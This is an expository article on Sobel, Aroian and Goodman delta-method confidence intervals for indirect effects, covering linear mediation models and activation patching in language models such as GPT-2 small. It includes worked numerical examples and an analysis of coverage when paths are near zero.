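# Sobel and delta-method confidence intervals for indirect effects, in regression mediation models and in activation patching of neural networks

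## Indirect effects in statistics and inside neural networks

An indirect effect is the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Epidemiologists and social scientists estimate indirect effects from surveys and trials, usually as the product of two regression coefficients. The classical confidence interval for that product is the Sobel interval, whose width is calculated with a calculus approximation called the delta method. Since about 2020, researchers who study the inner workings of language models have also measured indirect effects, treating a component of the neural network as the mediator. They use activation patching, which means running the network on one input while replacing the component's output with its value on another input. Both fields define the effect the same way, but their measurement errors arise differently, so an interval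 that suits one field may not be valid in the other.

### The linear mediation model

People who exercise more may have lower blood pressure partly because they carry less body fat, and partly for reasons that have nothing to do with fat. *The Mediation and Moderation Effect Association among Physical Activity, Body-Fat Percentage*, a study of Chinese adults, applies mediation models to variables of this kind. Let X be a person's weekly hours of exercise, M the body-fat percentage and Y the systolic blood pressure. The linear mediation model has two equations:

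M = i + aX + error

Y = j + c′X + bM + error

Here i and j are intercepts. The coefficient a, or a-path, is the effect of exercise on body fat. The coefficient b, or b-path, is the effect of body fat on blood pressure among people who exercise equally. The coefficient c′ is the direct effect of exercise, the part of its effect on blood pressure that does not go through body fat.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = (j + bi) + (c′ + ab)X + error. The total effect of an hour of exercise, usually written c, is therefore c′ + ab, and the indirect effect is ab. In an invented example, an hour of exercise lowers body fat by 0.5 percentage points (a = −0.5), each point of body fat adds 0.8 mmHg of blood pressure (b = 0.8), and c′ = −0.6. Then ab = −0.4 and c = −1.0, so 40% of the reduction in blood pressure comes through lower body fat.

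An analyst can also estimate the indirect effect by regressing Y on X with and without M and taking the difference between the coefficients on X, c − c′. *Methods for Modeling Autocorrelation and Handling Missing Data in Mediation Analysis* notes that this difference equals the product ab in linear models with no missing values. Saunders and Blume (2017) point out in *A classical regression framework for mediation analysis* that the two can differ in other cases. The model also has no XM term, so using it means assuming that a point of body fat does the same harm to sedentary and athletic people. If the harm differs, the single number ab can't describe the indirect effect.

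### A definition that does not depend on regression

The product ab belongs to one particular model. A more general definition uses potential outcomes, the values that a variable would take under conditions that may never occur. Write M(x) for the body fat a person would have after exercising x hours a week, and Y(x, m) for the blood pressure that person would have with x hours of exercise and body fat m. The natural indirect effect of moving from x* hours to x hours is the average over people of

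Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*))

The first term describes someone who exercises x hours and has the body fat that results. The second describes the same person, still exercising x hours, but with the body fat that x* hours would have produced. Only the mediator differs between the two terms, so any difference in blood pressure must come through it. In the linear model, the difference is b(M(x) − M(x*)), which averages to ab(x − x*). Cheng, Spiegelman and Li (2021) give this result in *Estimating the natural indirect effect and the mediation proportion* and add that it requires only correct equations for the means of M and Y, so the mediator's errors need not be normally distributed.

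The definition solved an old difficulty. A researcher can isolate a direct effect by holding the mediator constant, but there is nothing to hold constant that would block the direct path and leave the indirect one open. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, got round this by switching the mediator's value instead of fixing it. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which in turn affects the disease. To find the indirect effect for one patient, withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as he would have taken while on it. (Pearl thus keeps the exposure at its reference level x*, where the formula above keeps it at x. The two versions agree in a linear model without interaction, and can differ in a neural network.)

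Nobody knows what dose of aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated, because a doctor could learn it only by treating the patient, who would then no longer be untreated. Saunders and Blume write that outcomes that combine one exposure with the mediator value from another "can never be observed". Estimates from human data therefore rely on assumptions that connect these outcomes to quantities a study can measure.

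Cheng and colleagues set out these assumptions. Consistency requires a person's potential outcome under their actual exposure and mediator values to equal their recorded outcome, which presupposes a clearly defined exposure ("exercise" may be too vague). The other assumptions concern confounders, variables that influence both a supposed cause and its effect. After adjustment for measured covariates, no confounder may remain between exposure and outcome, between mediator and outcome, or between exposure and mediator. Age, for instance, plausibly affects exercise, body fat and blood pressure, so the analyst has to include it in the regressions. A further assumption, cross-world independence, rules out any confounder of the mediator and the outcome that the exposure itself affects. If exercise improves sleep, and sleep influences both body fat and blood pressure, the assumption fails even in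 a study that measured sleep perfectly. Randomising exercise would remove confounding of the exposure, but body fat would still vary with diet, genes and other factors that were not randomised.

### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

Even if all those assumptions hold, another sample of people would give a different estimate of ab. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate across repeated samples. A researcher has only one sample and must estimate the standard error from it. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, a tutorial on testing statistical procedures with artificial data, distinguishes the empirical standard error (how much the estimates actually vary) from the model standard error (the value the formula gives). Much of the case against the Sobel interval is based on a gap between the two.

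A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval does contain the true value. For an estimate with a roughly normal distribution, the usual interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and the Sobel interval applies this formula to ab. A nominal 95% interval that covers the true value 99% of the time is conservative, meaning that it is wider than necessary and misses effects that a narrower interval would detect. Over-coverage tends to occur when the model standard error exceeds the empirical one. Possible causes of under-coverage include a standard error that is too small, an estimate with a skewed distribution, and bias.

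Bias is a particular concern in mediation studies because more data do not remove it. As the sample grows, the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value and its coverage falls. An unmeasured confounder of body fat and blood pressure would cause this problem, and no choice of interval would correct it.

A small simulation in the same tutorial illustrates that coverage is a property of the procedure, not of any one interval. The simulation drew 30 observations from a normal distribution and computed the textbook 95% interval for the mean, 30,000 times. Coverage was 95.0% overall, but 91.5% among the third of samples with the smallest estimated standard errors and 98.0% among the third with the largest. The tutorial advises analysts not to worry about this, since they cannot tell which third a single dataset belongs to.

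### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

A language model such as GPT-2 small takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Attention heads are components that move information from one position in the text to another. A component's activations are the numbers it computes on a given input.

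Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how this model predicts the name of the person who receives an object. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. On a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", since e^3.56 is about 35. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calls patching a central experimental tool of the field and reports that logit difference is still commonly used for such work.

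Patching requires a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is the sentence about Mary and John. The corrupted prompt has the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", so that no name repeats and no answer stands out. A researcher then measures the effect of one attention head as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the head's activation.
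2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the head's activation with the saved one and let all later layers compute as usual. Record the new logit difference.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

If the logit difference was 3.5 in the clean run and 3.1 in the patched run (invented figures again), the patching effect is −0.4, so the head's normal activation contributed 0.4 to the logit difference in favor of the correct answer. The measurement takes two prompts and three passes through the network, the same count *PatchLens* (2026) gives in its explanation for non-experts. Researchers usually repeat it for every head, or for every layer and position, to find out which parts of the network matter. They can also put a clean activation into the corrupted run, which is called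 denoising and can give a different answer from the noising described here.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a patch reveals only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Changing all the names reveals every component relevant to the task. If the researcher instead keeps Mary and John in place and makes Mary the giver, the patch traces the identity and position of the indirect object. Components that only detect that a name occurs twice may then show no effect.

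### How mediation analysis reached language models

The four steps compute a natural indirect effect. Here x is the clean prompt, x* is the corrupted prompt, M is the head's activation and Y is the logit difference. Step 2 gives Y(x, M(x)) and step 3 gives Y(x, M(x*)), so the patching effect is the expression defined earlier with its sign reversed.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this reading to language models. Earlier methods either tested what information a model's activations contained, without showing that the model used it, or examined only the model's behaviour. To study gender bias, Vig and colleagues treated single neurons and attention heads as mediators between input and output, much like aspirin in Pearl's example. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she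 ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. A neuron's indirect effect was the proportional change in the ratio when the sentence kept "nurse" but the neuron took the value it would have had for "man". In a related experiment on attention, intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

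Vig and colleagues also noted that a researcher can run a language model on the same sentence under any intervention. This is an advantage over medicine, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, a limitation known as the "fundamental problem of causal inference."

In the exercise study, the analyst observes only one actual value each of X, M and Y per person, and so has to estimate a and b by comparing different people. Each estimate has its own standard error, and the Sobel interval accounts for the resulting uncertainty in their product. In a network, step 3 outputs Y(x, M(x*)), the term that can never be observed in a human being. Because the researcher sets the activation directly, there is no a-path or b-path to estimate by regression and no confounder to adjust for. The computation is deterministic, so a second run returns the same number, apart from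 tiny rounding differences on some hardware. For one prompt pair and one corruption, the effect therefore has a standard error of zero. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) also state in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a component's causal effect can be computed exactly when the input and its corruption are fixed.

Most researchers want to know what a head does in sentences of this type, not just in one sentence, but they run only some of those sentences. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, so the prompts are a random sample from a generator. The quantity of interest is the average patching effect over all the prompts the generator could produce, and the estimate is the average over the prompts it did produce.

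The effect can vary considerably between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for the connections between components in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patched all 144 heads at once on 1,000 prompt pairs and reported an average fall in the logit difference of 3.68, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.15. If that is the usual 1.96 standard errors, the fall had a standard deviation of about 2.4 across pairs, and the interval is narrow only because the sample was large.

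The corruption can also add randomness. A different set of three random names might give a different effect for the same clean sentence. Some experiments corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its words, so each draw of noise defines a slightly different comparison. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that the results are highly sensitive to the amount of noise. A researcher can average over more draws with some extra computing, whereas the analyst of the exercise study would have to recruit more people.

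Coverage therefore refers to a different kind of repetition in each field. Repeating the exercise study means drawing new people and estimating a and b again. Repeating activation patching means keeping the same network and redrawing only the prompts and any random corruption.

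## Computing the Sobel interval

The Sobel interval estimates how much the product ab would vary from one sample of people to another, using only the two coefficients and their standard errors. Folmer applied the delta method to indirect effects in 1981. The interval is named after Michael Sobel, who published it in *Asymptotic Confidence Intervals for Indirect Effects in Structural Equation Models* (1982).

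In an invented trial, a school randomly assigns 160 children, half to a reading programme and half to ordinary lessons. The programme adds 0.40 hours of reading a week (a = 0.40, standard error 0.15). Among children in the same group, each extra hour of weekly reading is associated with 0.30 more points on a test (b = 0.30, standard error 0.12). The estimated indirect effect of the programme through reading time is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 points.

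### The tangent approximation

Let a and b be the true coefficients, and suppose the estimates miss them by u and v. The product of the estimates is then

(a + u)(b + v) = ab + bu + av + uv

The product ab is the area of a rectangle with sides a and b. If the estimates of a and b are too high by u and v, the estimated area is too large by two strips, bu and av, and a small corner, uv. For example, if the true values of a and b were 0.40 and 0.30 and each estimate were one standard error too high, the strips would have areas of 0.045 and 0.048 and the corner 0.018.

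The delta method keeps the strips and drops the corner. Geometrically, it replaces the curved surface of the product with the flat plane that touches it at the point (a, b). On that plane the product rises by b for each unit of a, and by a for each unit of b. The remaining error, bu + av, is a weighted sum, and the usual rule for the variance of a sum gives

var(ab) ≈ a²·var(b) + b²·var(a) + 2ab·cov(a, b)

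Here var(a) and var(b) are the squared standard errors, and cov(a, b) is the covariance of the two estimates, which is positive if they tend to err in the same direction. *The Epidemiologic Comparison of Two Correlated Relative Risks* gives the same formula for any smooth function of two variables, with the function's slopes in place of b and a. When the estimates are uncorrelated the last term disappears, and the square root of the rest is the Sobel standard error:

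SE = √(a²·var(b) + b²·var(a))

Since nobody knows the true a and b, the analyst inserts the estimates. For the reading programme:

1. a²·var(b) = 0.40² × 0.12² = 0.002304
2. b²·var(a) = 0.30² × 0.15² = 0.002025
3. SE = √0.004329 = 0.0658
4. z = 0.12 / 0.0658 = 1.82
5. The 95% interval is 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.0658, or −0.009 to 0.249.

The two inputs come from ordinary regression output. *A cautionary note on the power of the test* gives their formulas for a sample of n people. The variance of the a estimate is the residual variance of M divided by n times the variance of X. The variance of the b estimate is the residual variance of Y divided by n times the residual variance of M. Variation in the mediator that the exposure does not explain therefore makes a less precise and b more precise. For example, a programme that determined reading time almost completely would leave little independent variation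 in reading time to estimate b from.

Both variances are inversely proportional to n, so quadrupling the sample halves the Sobel standard error. If the estimates stayed the same, adding about 25 children would move the lower end of the interval above zero.

### What the formula assumes

Dropping the covariance term is usually safe with two ordinary regressions. Cheng and colleagues prove that estimates from the mediator model and the outcome model are uncorrelated in large samples, even when one or both models are logistic. In the linear case, the estimate of a depends only on each child's X and M, while the estimate of b also depends on the errors in Y. If the outcome equation is correct, those errors average zero whatever the values of X and M, so the estimate of b is right on average whether the estimate of a is high or low.

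Analysts who estimate the paths in some other way should check the covariance between the estimates, since it can change the conclusion. If the two estimates in the example had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would rise to 0.075. A correlation of −0.3 would lower it to 0.055, giving an interval of 0.012 to 0.228, which excludes zero.

At least one path must also be clearly different from zero. The slopes of the product ab are b and a, so if both coefficients are zero, both slopes are zero, and the only error left is the product of the two estimation errors, which the method ignores. One non-zero path is enough to avoid this. *Inference under First-Order Degeneracy* (2026) treats the problem as a general limitation of the delta method, which in its standard form requires a non-zero gradient. *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways*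 (2026) proves that when the true indirect effect is zero, the ratio of the estimate to its Sobel standard error is standard normal in large samples only if one of the two paths is not zero.

The z-values of the two paths, z_a = a/SE(a) and z_b = b/SE(b), give a rough check on how much variance the formula omits by dropping the corner. If the errors are independent, the variance of the corner divided by the variance of the strips is 1/(z_a² + z_b²). This follows from simple algebra and is not a published rule. For the reading programme, z_a is 2.67 and z_b is 2.50, so the corner's variance is about 7% of the strips' variance. If both z-values were 1, it would be 50%.

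The multiplier 1.96 assumes a normal distribution. In large samples the estimates of a and b are approximately normal, and so is any weighted sum of them, but the corner term skews their product. Preacher and Leonardelli, in *Calculation for the Sobel Test*, an online calculator with explanatory notes, warn that the test works well only in large samples. They recommend it only to people without the raw data, such as someone checking a published table of coefficients.

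The two linear equations must be correct as well. The usual regression standard errors assume that the errors in M and Y have the same spread at every level of the predictors. Cheng and colleagues instead use "sandwich" standard errors, which do not need that assumption and work in the same Sobel formula. If the relationships are not linear, least squares still estimates the best-fitting straight lines. For that case, Zhang and Ding (2022), in *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*, suggest bootstrapping, or re-estimating the effect on many resamples of the data. Neither remedy deals with confounding, for which Zhang and Ding calculate a "robustness value", the minimum strength of confounding that would reduce the estimate to zero or bring zero into the confidence interval.

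Finally, ordinary regression calculates standard errors as if the 160 children were independent. Children in one class share a teacher, and repeated tests of one child give similar results, so these standard errors will usually be too small. *Sample size determination for mediation analysis of longitudinal data* therefore estimates the paths with a multilevel model, which accounts for the grouping, and then applies Sobel's formula, assuming that the two path estimates are independent. Preacher and Leonardelli advise reading the specialist literature before using the test on multilevel estimates.

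### The Aroian and Goodman variants

Two other formulas put the corner back, with opposite signs. If the errors u and v are independent, the corner has variance var(a)·var(b) and is uncorrelated with the strips. Adding it gives the variance that Preacher and Leonardelli trace to a paper by Aroian from the 1940s:

a²·var(b) + b²·var(a) + var(a)·var(b)

With the true a and b, this is the exact variance of the product. In practice the analyst has only estimates, and the square of an estimate is too large on average: the mean of (a + u)² is a² + var(a). Each of the first two terms therefore overshoots by var(a)·var(b) on average. Together they overshoot by twice that amount, although the exact variance contains it only once. Goodman's 1960 formula corrects this by subtracting the term:

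a²·var(b) + b²·var(a) − var(a)·var(b)

In the example, var(a)·var(b) is 0.0225 × 0.0144 = 0.000324, which makes little difference.

| Version | Standard error | z | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel | 0.0658 | 1.82 | −0.009 to 0.249 |
| Aroian | 0.0682 | 1.76 | −0.014 to 0.254 |
| Goodman | 0.0633 | 1.90 | −0.004 to 0.244 |

Preacher and Hayes (2008) write that the choice among such formulas usually has a negligible effect on a test's outcome. As the sample grows, the versions converge, because the extra term shrinks with the square of the sample size while the other two shrink only in proportion to the sample size. With four times as many children, the standard errors would be 0.0329 (Sobel), 0.0332 (Aroian) and 0.0326 (Goodman). The choice can still decide a borderline case. If z_a and z_b were both 2.77, Sobel's z would be almost exactly 1.96, Aroian's 1.90 and Goodman's 2.03.

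Goodman's variance is unbiased, but it is negative whenever z_a² + z_b² is below 1, which leaves no standard error to report. With a = 0.05, b = 0.06 and the same standard errors as before, the formula gives −0.0002. Preacher and Leonardelli recommend Aroian's version because it does not assume that the product of the two standard errors is vanishingly small. Its drawback is that its standard error is always larger than Sobel's, which is already too large when both paths are near zero.

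According to Preacher and Leonardelli, a 1986 article by Baron and Kenny popularised Aroian's formula under the name "Sobel test". A reported "Sobel test" may therefore use either Sobel's formula or Aroian's, and readers can tell which only by recomputing the result from the coefficients.

### Two significant paths and an interval that includes zero

In the reading programme, the paths a (z = 2.67, p = 0.008) and b (z = 2.50, p = 0.012) are each statistically significant. If neither coefficient is zero, their product is not zero either. Yet the Sobel interval, from −0.009 to 0.249, includes zero, and the corresponding test gives p = 0.07.

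The formula makes this outcome common. Dividing the product and its standard error by SE(a)·SE(b) and rearranging gives

1/z² = 1/z_a² + 1/z_b²

Sobel's z therefore depends only on the z-values of the two paths, which is why Preacher and Leonardelli's calculator also accepts two t-statistics without coefficients. Sobel's z is always smaller in magnitude than either path's z-value. If the paths have equal z-values, each must reach 2.77, a p-value of about 0.006, before the 95% interval excludes zero. If one path is estimated very precisely relative to its size, Sobel's z nearly equals the z-value of the other.

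Most of this interval lies above zero, and the fact that it includes zero does not show that the programme has no indirect effect. But an analyst who looked only at the Sobel interval would report no significant mediation, even though the path from programme to mediator and the path from mediator to outcome are both significant.

### Models with an exposure-mediator interaction

The product ab no longer identifies the natural indirect effect if the exposure and mediator interact, or if a binary mediator or outcome requires a nonlinear model (Cui, Yang and Yang, 2026, *Power and sample size calculations for causal mediation analysis*). The delta method still works, but the analyst has to apply it to a different expression.

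With an interaction, the outcome equation gains a term hXM, so that an extra hour of reading can be worth more to children in the programme than to the others. At exposure level x, the effect of the mediator is b + hx. Valeri and VanderWeele (2013), in *Mediation analysis allowing for exposure-mediator interactions and causal interpretation*, give the natural indirect effect of moving from x* to x as

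a(b + hx)(x − x*)

This is the old product with b + hx as the b-path, so its standard error has the Sobel form. For an exposure that moves from 0 to 1, it is

√(a²·var(b + h) + (b + h)²·var(a))

where var(b + h) = var(b) + var(h) + 2cov(b, h). The covariance of b and h is rarely zero, because both come from the same regression. A published table of coefficients and standard errors is therefore not enough for the calculation, and the analyst needs the full covariance matrix of the estimates.

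Valeri and VanderWeele illustrate the difference with fictitious data on depressed residents of a retirement home. The exposure is a new cognitive therapy, the mediator is how positively residents interpret a recent failure, and the outcome is life satisfaction. Without an interaction term, a is 0.819 (standard error 0.299) and b is 0.672 (0.169). The indirect effect is 0.550, with a standard error of 0.244 and an interval of 0.072 to 1.028, which match the Sobel formula. But they simulated the outcome with an interaction, and when they include that term, b falls to 0.306, h is 0.745, and the indirect effect rises to 0.819 × (0.306 + 0.745) = 0.860. The first interval was therefore centered on an estimate that was too low.

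The indirect effect also depends on the level at which the exposure is held while the mediator changes. The estimate of 0.860 is for an exposure held at 1, the new therapy. Pearl's version holds the exposure at the reference level, 0, which gives 0.819 × 0.306 = 0.250 with the same coefficients. Valeri and VanderWeele's software can report both, as the "total" and "pure" natural indirect effects. It uses the delta method by default and offers bootstrapping as an option. Valeri and VanderWeele recommend the bootstrap for small samples, but cite an analysis of 26 million people for which it would have been infeasible.

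### Binary mediators and outcomes

To estimate the variance of an indirect effect with the delta method, we write the effect as a function of all the estimated parameters and find the function's slope with respect to each one. We then multiply the slopes for every pair of parameters by the covariance of that pair and add up the results. For the function ab, this gives the formula with the covariance term. *Direct and Indirect Effects in Linear Structural Equation Models* (Sobel, 1987) applies this method to total indirect effects, which can combine several paths.

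Cheng and colleagues do the calculation for four types of data, assuming no exposure-mediator interaction. They model binary variables with logistic regression, in which a coefficient is a change in the log odds. In the table, p(x) is the probability that a binary mediator is present at exposure level x.

| Mediator | Outcome | Indirect effect of moving from x* to x | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Continuous | ab(x − x*) | Units of the outcome |
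| Binary | Continuous | b[p(x) − p(x*)] | Units of the outcome |
| Continuous | Binary, rare | About ab(x − x*) | Log odds ratio |
| Binary | Binary, rare | About log{[1 − p(x) + p(x)eᵇ] / [1 − p(x*) + p(x*)eᵇ]} | Log odds ratio |

Suppose the school recorded only whether each child reads daily, and the 0.40 is a logistic coefficient. If half the children outside the programme read daily, the programme raises the share to 59.9%. With b = 0.30 points for daily reading, the indirect effect is 0.30 × 0.099 = 0.030 points, a quarter of the product ab. If only 4.7% read daily without the programme, the share rises to 6.9% and the effect is 0.007 points. The effects differ even though the coefficients are the same, because a fixed change in log odds changes a probability most when it is near one half. For the same reason, a model that adjusts for covariates gives a different effect at each covariate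 value, so the analyst has to state which values the interval refers to.

In the first of these cases, the slope of the effect with respect to b is the change in probability, 0.099. The slope with respect to a is b·p(1)·(1 − p(1)), or 0.30 × 0.599 × 0.401 = 0.072. If we treat the share of daily readers outside the programme as known, the standard error is √(0.099² × 0.0144 + 0.072² × 0.0225) = 0.016, and the interval is −0.002 to 0.061. A full calculation also includes the intercept of the logistic regression, which has its own variance and a covariance with a.

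For a rare binary outcome and a continuous mediator, the Sobel formula applies directly on the log-odds scale. If the outcome were winning a rare school prize, the indirect effect of 0.12 would correspond to an odds ratio of e^0.12 = 1.13. Exponentiating the ends of the Sobel interval gives an interval of 0.99 to 1.28 for the odds ratio.

Cheng and colleagues found that the approximation worked well when fewer than 5% of people had the outcome but could be substantially biased when the outcome was common. For a continuous mediator, the exact expression averages over the mediator's distribution, using integrals that have no closed form. Cheng and colleagues evaluate these integrals numerically and add the mediator's residual variance to the list of parameters. The delta method then proceeds as before. In their simulations, binary outcomes needed far larger samples than continuous ones for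 satisfactory coverage. *Causal indirect effect of an HIV curative treatment* (2025) uses a similar three-part gradient, including a part for the mediator's variance, where the mediator is a laboratory measurement with a detection limit.

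## Why the Sobel standard error is too large near zero, and what that does to coverage

Sobel's formula leaves out the corner term but still overstates the variance of the product on average, as Goodman's correction implies. The excess is trivial for a strong effect, but near zero it helps make the interval so wide that it almost never excludes zero.

### The size of the overestimate

A coefficient is "near zero" if it is small relative to its standard error, so it is convenient to measure both paths in those units. Let A be the true a divided by its standard error, and B the true b divided by its standard error. If the two estimates are independent and unbiased, dividing every variance by var(a)·var(b) gives:

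- Exact variance of the product: A² + B² + 1
- Sobel's formula with the true coefficients: A² + B²
- Sobel's formula with estimates, on average: A² + B² + 2

The 1 in the first line is the corner, and the 2 in the last line comes from squaring the estimates. The ratios in this table come from the algebra, not from a published simulation.

| A | B | Exact variance | Average Sobel variance | Ratio |
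|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 2.67 | 2.5 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0 | 26 | 27 | 1.04 |

The fourth row uses the reading programme's estimates as the true values. The average Sobel variance in that row is 7% too large, but the standard error is only about 3% too large. The last row shows that the excess is small when one path is strong, even if the other is zero.

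A larger sample usually helps, because A and B grow with the square root of the sample size. But if both coefficients are exactly zero, A and B stay at zero however large the sample is, and the average Sobel variance is still twice the true variance.

In this case, the Sobel standard error is on average only about 25% larger than the product's actual standard deviation. A doubled variance would normally make it 41% too large, but the standard error varies so much between samples that its average is lower.

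### When both paths are zero

A standard error that is 25% or 41% too large would not by itself distort the test severely. If an estimate were normally distributed and its standard error were always 41% too large, a nominal 5% test would reject a true null hypothesis about 0.6% of the time. The Sobel test does so only about 0.009% of the time.

To see why, rearrange the earlier formula that links Sobel's z to the z-values of the two paths:

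z = z_a·z_b / √(z_a² + z_b²)

*Subsampling-based Tests in Mediation Analysis* (Roy, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof of how this statistic behaves and credits the result to Glonek (1993).

1. If both true coefficients are zero, z_a and z_b are independent standard normal variables in large samples. Plot them as a point in a plane, at distance R from the origin and angle θ, so that z_a = R cos θ and z_b = R sin θ.
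2. The square root in the formula is then R, and z = R cos θ sin θ = ½R sin 2θ.
3. All directions are equally likely, so θ is uniform around the circle. Doubling the angle goes around the circle twice and leaves it uniform, so sin 2θ has the same distribution as sin θ.
4. R sin θ is a standard normal variable. The Sobel statistic is therefore distributed as half a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1/4.

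The test compares z with 1.96, as if z had a variance of 1. But z is distributed here as half a standard normal variable, so it reaches 1.96 in absolute value only when the full variable reaches 3.92, which happens in about one sample in 11,300. The 95% Sobel interval excludes zero only in those samples, so its coverage is 99.991%.

The rate is so low because samples with a large product also have a large standard error. In the units used above, a point at distance R has a standard error of R and a product of at most R²/2, so the ratio of the product to the standard error is at most R/2. When both paths look strong by chance, the estimated effect is large, but the interval around it is also wide.

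Other methods have the same weakness to a lesser degree. If an analyst declares mediation only when both paths are significant at the 5% level, the false positive rate when both paths are zero is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. That is 28 times the Sobel rate but still far below 5%. *Efficient Adjusted Joint Significance Test and Sobel-Type* (2023) describes both Sobel-type and bootstrap intervals as inadequate when both paths are zero.

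### When only one path is zero

If b is zero but a is not, the Sobel statistic does approach a standard normal distribution as the sample grows. How quickly it gets there depends on A. Numerical integration of the formula for z, with independent normal estimates, gives the following false positive rates for a nominal 5% test. (These are calculations for this example, not published figures.)

| True a-path, in standard errors | False positive rate when b = 0 |
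|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009% |
| 1 | 0.06% |
| 2.5 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| Very large | 5% |

When the a-path is 2.5 standard errors from zero, its estimate is usually statistically significant, yet the Sobel test still rejects a true null hypothesis less than a sixth as often as its nominal level allows. The large-sample theory is correct, but it may describe a study poorly unless the study estimates one path very precisely.

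The test's false positive rate never rises above 5%. As the previous section showed, Sobel's z is always closer to zero than either path's z-value, so the test rejects only when both paths are significant. If the indirect effect is zero, at least one path is zero, and that path is significant only 5% of the time. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Large-scale Single Mediator Hypothesis Testing*, use the same inequality to show that the Sobel p-value always exceeds the larger of the two path p-values.

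A test with too few false positives also misses real effects. If both true paths equal one standard error, the indirect effect is real, but the same kind of integration gives a rejection rate of only about 0.35%. Declaring mediation at random in 5% of studies would detect the effect about 14 times as often. *A Nearly Similar Powerful Test for Mediation* (2020) describes this as a general problem near zero, where a test's power can fall far below its nominal 5% level.

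It finds the problem in every test from an influential 2002 study, *A comparison of methods to test mediation and other intervening variable effects*, in which MacKinnon et al. simulated 14 ways of testing an indirect effect. Two methods that use the distribution of the product and two that compare coefficients with and without the mediator had the most accurate false positive rates and the greatest power, but these four produced too many false positives in one important case. Testing the two paths separately and requiring both to be significant gave the best overall balance between false positives and power.

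The loss of power matters most in genetics, where a study may test thousands of possible mediators and most have neither path. Roy and colleagues simulated this situation with 600 people per dataset. The Sobel test was conservative when 80% of the datasets had neither path and the rest had only one, and also when 40% had neither.

They also analysed a trial of metformin, a diabetes drug, in 82 cancer survivors. They tested seven fatty acids in the blood as possible mediators of the drug's effect on two markers of inflammation, 14 tests in all. The smallest Sobel p-value was 0.27. If there were no mediation and the p-values were accurate, about four of the 14 should have been below that. The tests share the same patients, so the p-values could all be high by chance, but the variance of 1/4 would also produce this pattern.

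### Why the interval can also be too narrow

A test of zero concerns only the case where the true effect is zero. When the true effect is not zero, the Sobel interval can contain it less often than its nominal level, and the misses tend to be on one side.

The product of two independent normal estimates is skewed unless at least one true coefficient is zero. Its skewness, again by direct calculation, is

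6AB / (A² + B² + 1)^(3/2)

The skewness has the same sign as the indirect effect. Its size peaks at 1.15, when each path equals its own standard error, and shrinks as the paths become stronger. For the reading programme estimate it is about 0.73, compared with zero for a normal distribution, so a symmetric interval is the wrong shape.

The standard error makes the imbalance worse, because it moves with the estimate. Suppose the true coefficients of the reading programme are 0.40 and 0.30, so the true effect is 0.12, and compare two unlucky samples:

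| | Both paths 1.5 standard errors too low | Both paths 1.5 standard errors too high |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of a and b | 0.175 and 0.12 | 0.625 and 0.48 |
| Estimated effect | 0.021 | 0.300 |
| Sobel standard error | 0.028 | 0.104 |
| 95% interval | −0.033 to 0.075 | 0.096 to 0.504 |
| Contains 0.12? | No | Yes |

The errors in the coefficients are the same size in both samples, and the second sample's estimate is further from the true effect of 0.12. But its interval is nearly four times as wide, so it includes 0.12, while the short interval around the first sample's low estimate ends below it. Consistent with this, Saunders and Blume note, citing earlier simulations, that Sobel intervals tend to lie too close to zero, to the left of a positive effect and to the right of a negative one.

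*The Distribution of the Product Explains Normal Theory Mediation Confidence Interval Estimation* tested the connection in a simulation. Coverage fell as the product became more skewed in either direction. The imbalance between misses on the two sides grew with skewness and kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are.

### Coverage in simulations

The simulations by Cheng and colleagues show both problems in one design. For a continuous mediator and outcome, they assigned a binary exposure with probability 0.5, set a to 0.408, and varied b and the direct effect to produce indirect effects from 0.0125 to 0.5. They simulated 5,000 datasets for each setting. With 150 people per dataset, the true a-path is 2.5 standard errors from zero. The second column below is calculated from their design, and the others contain their results.

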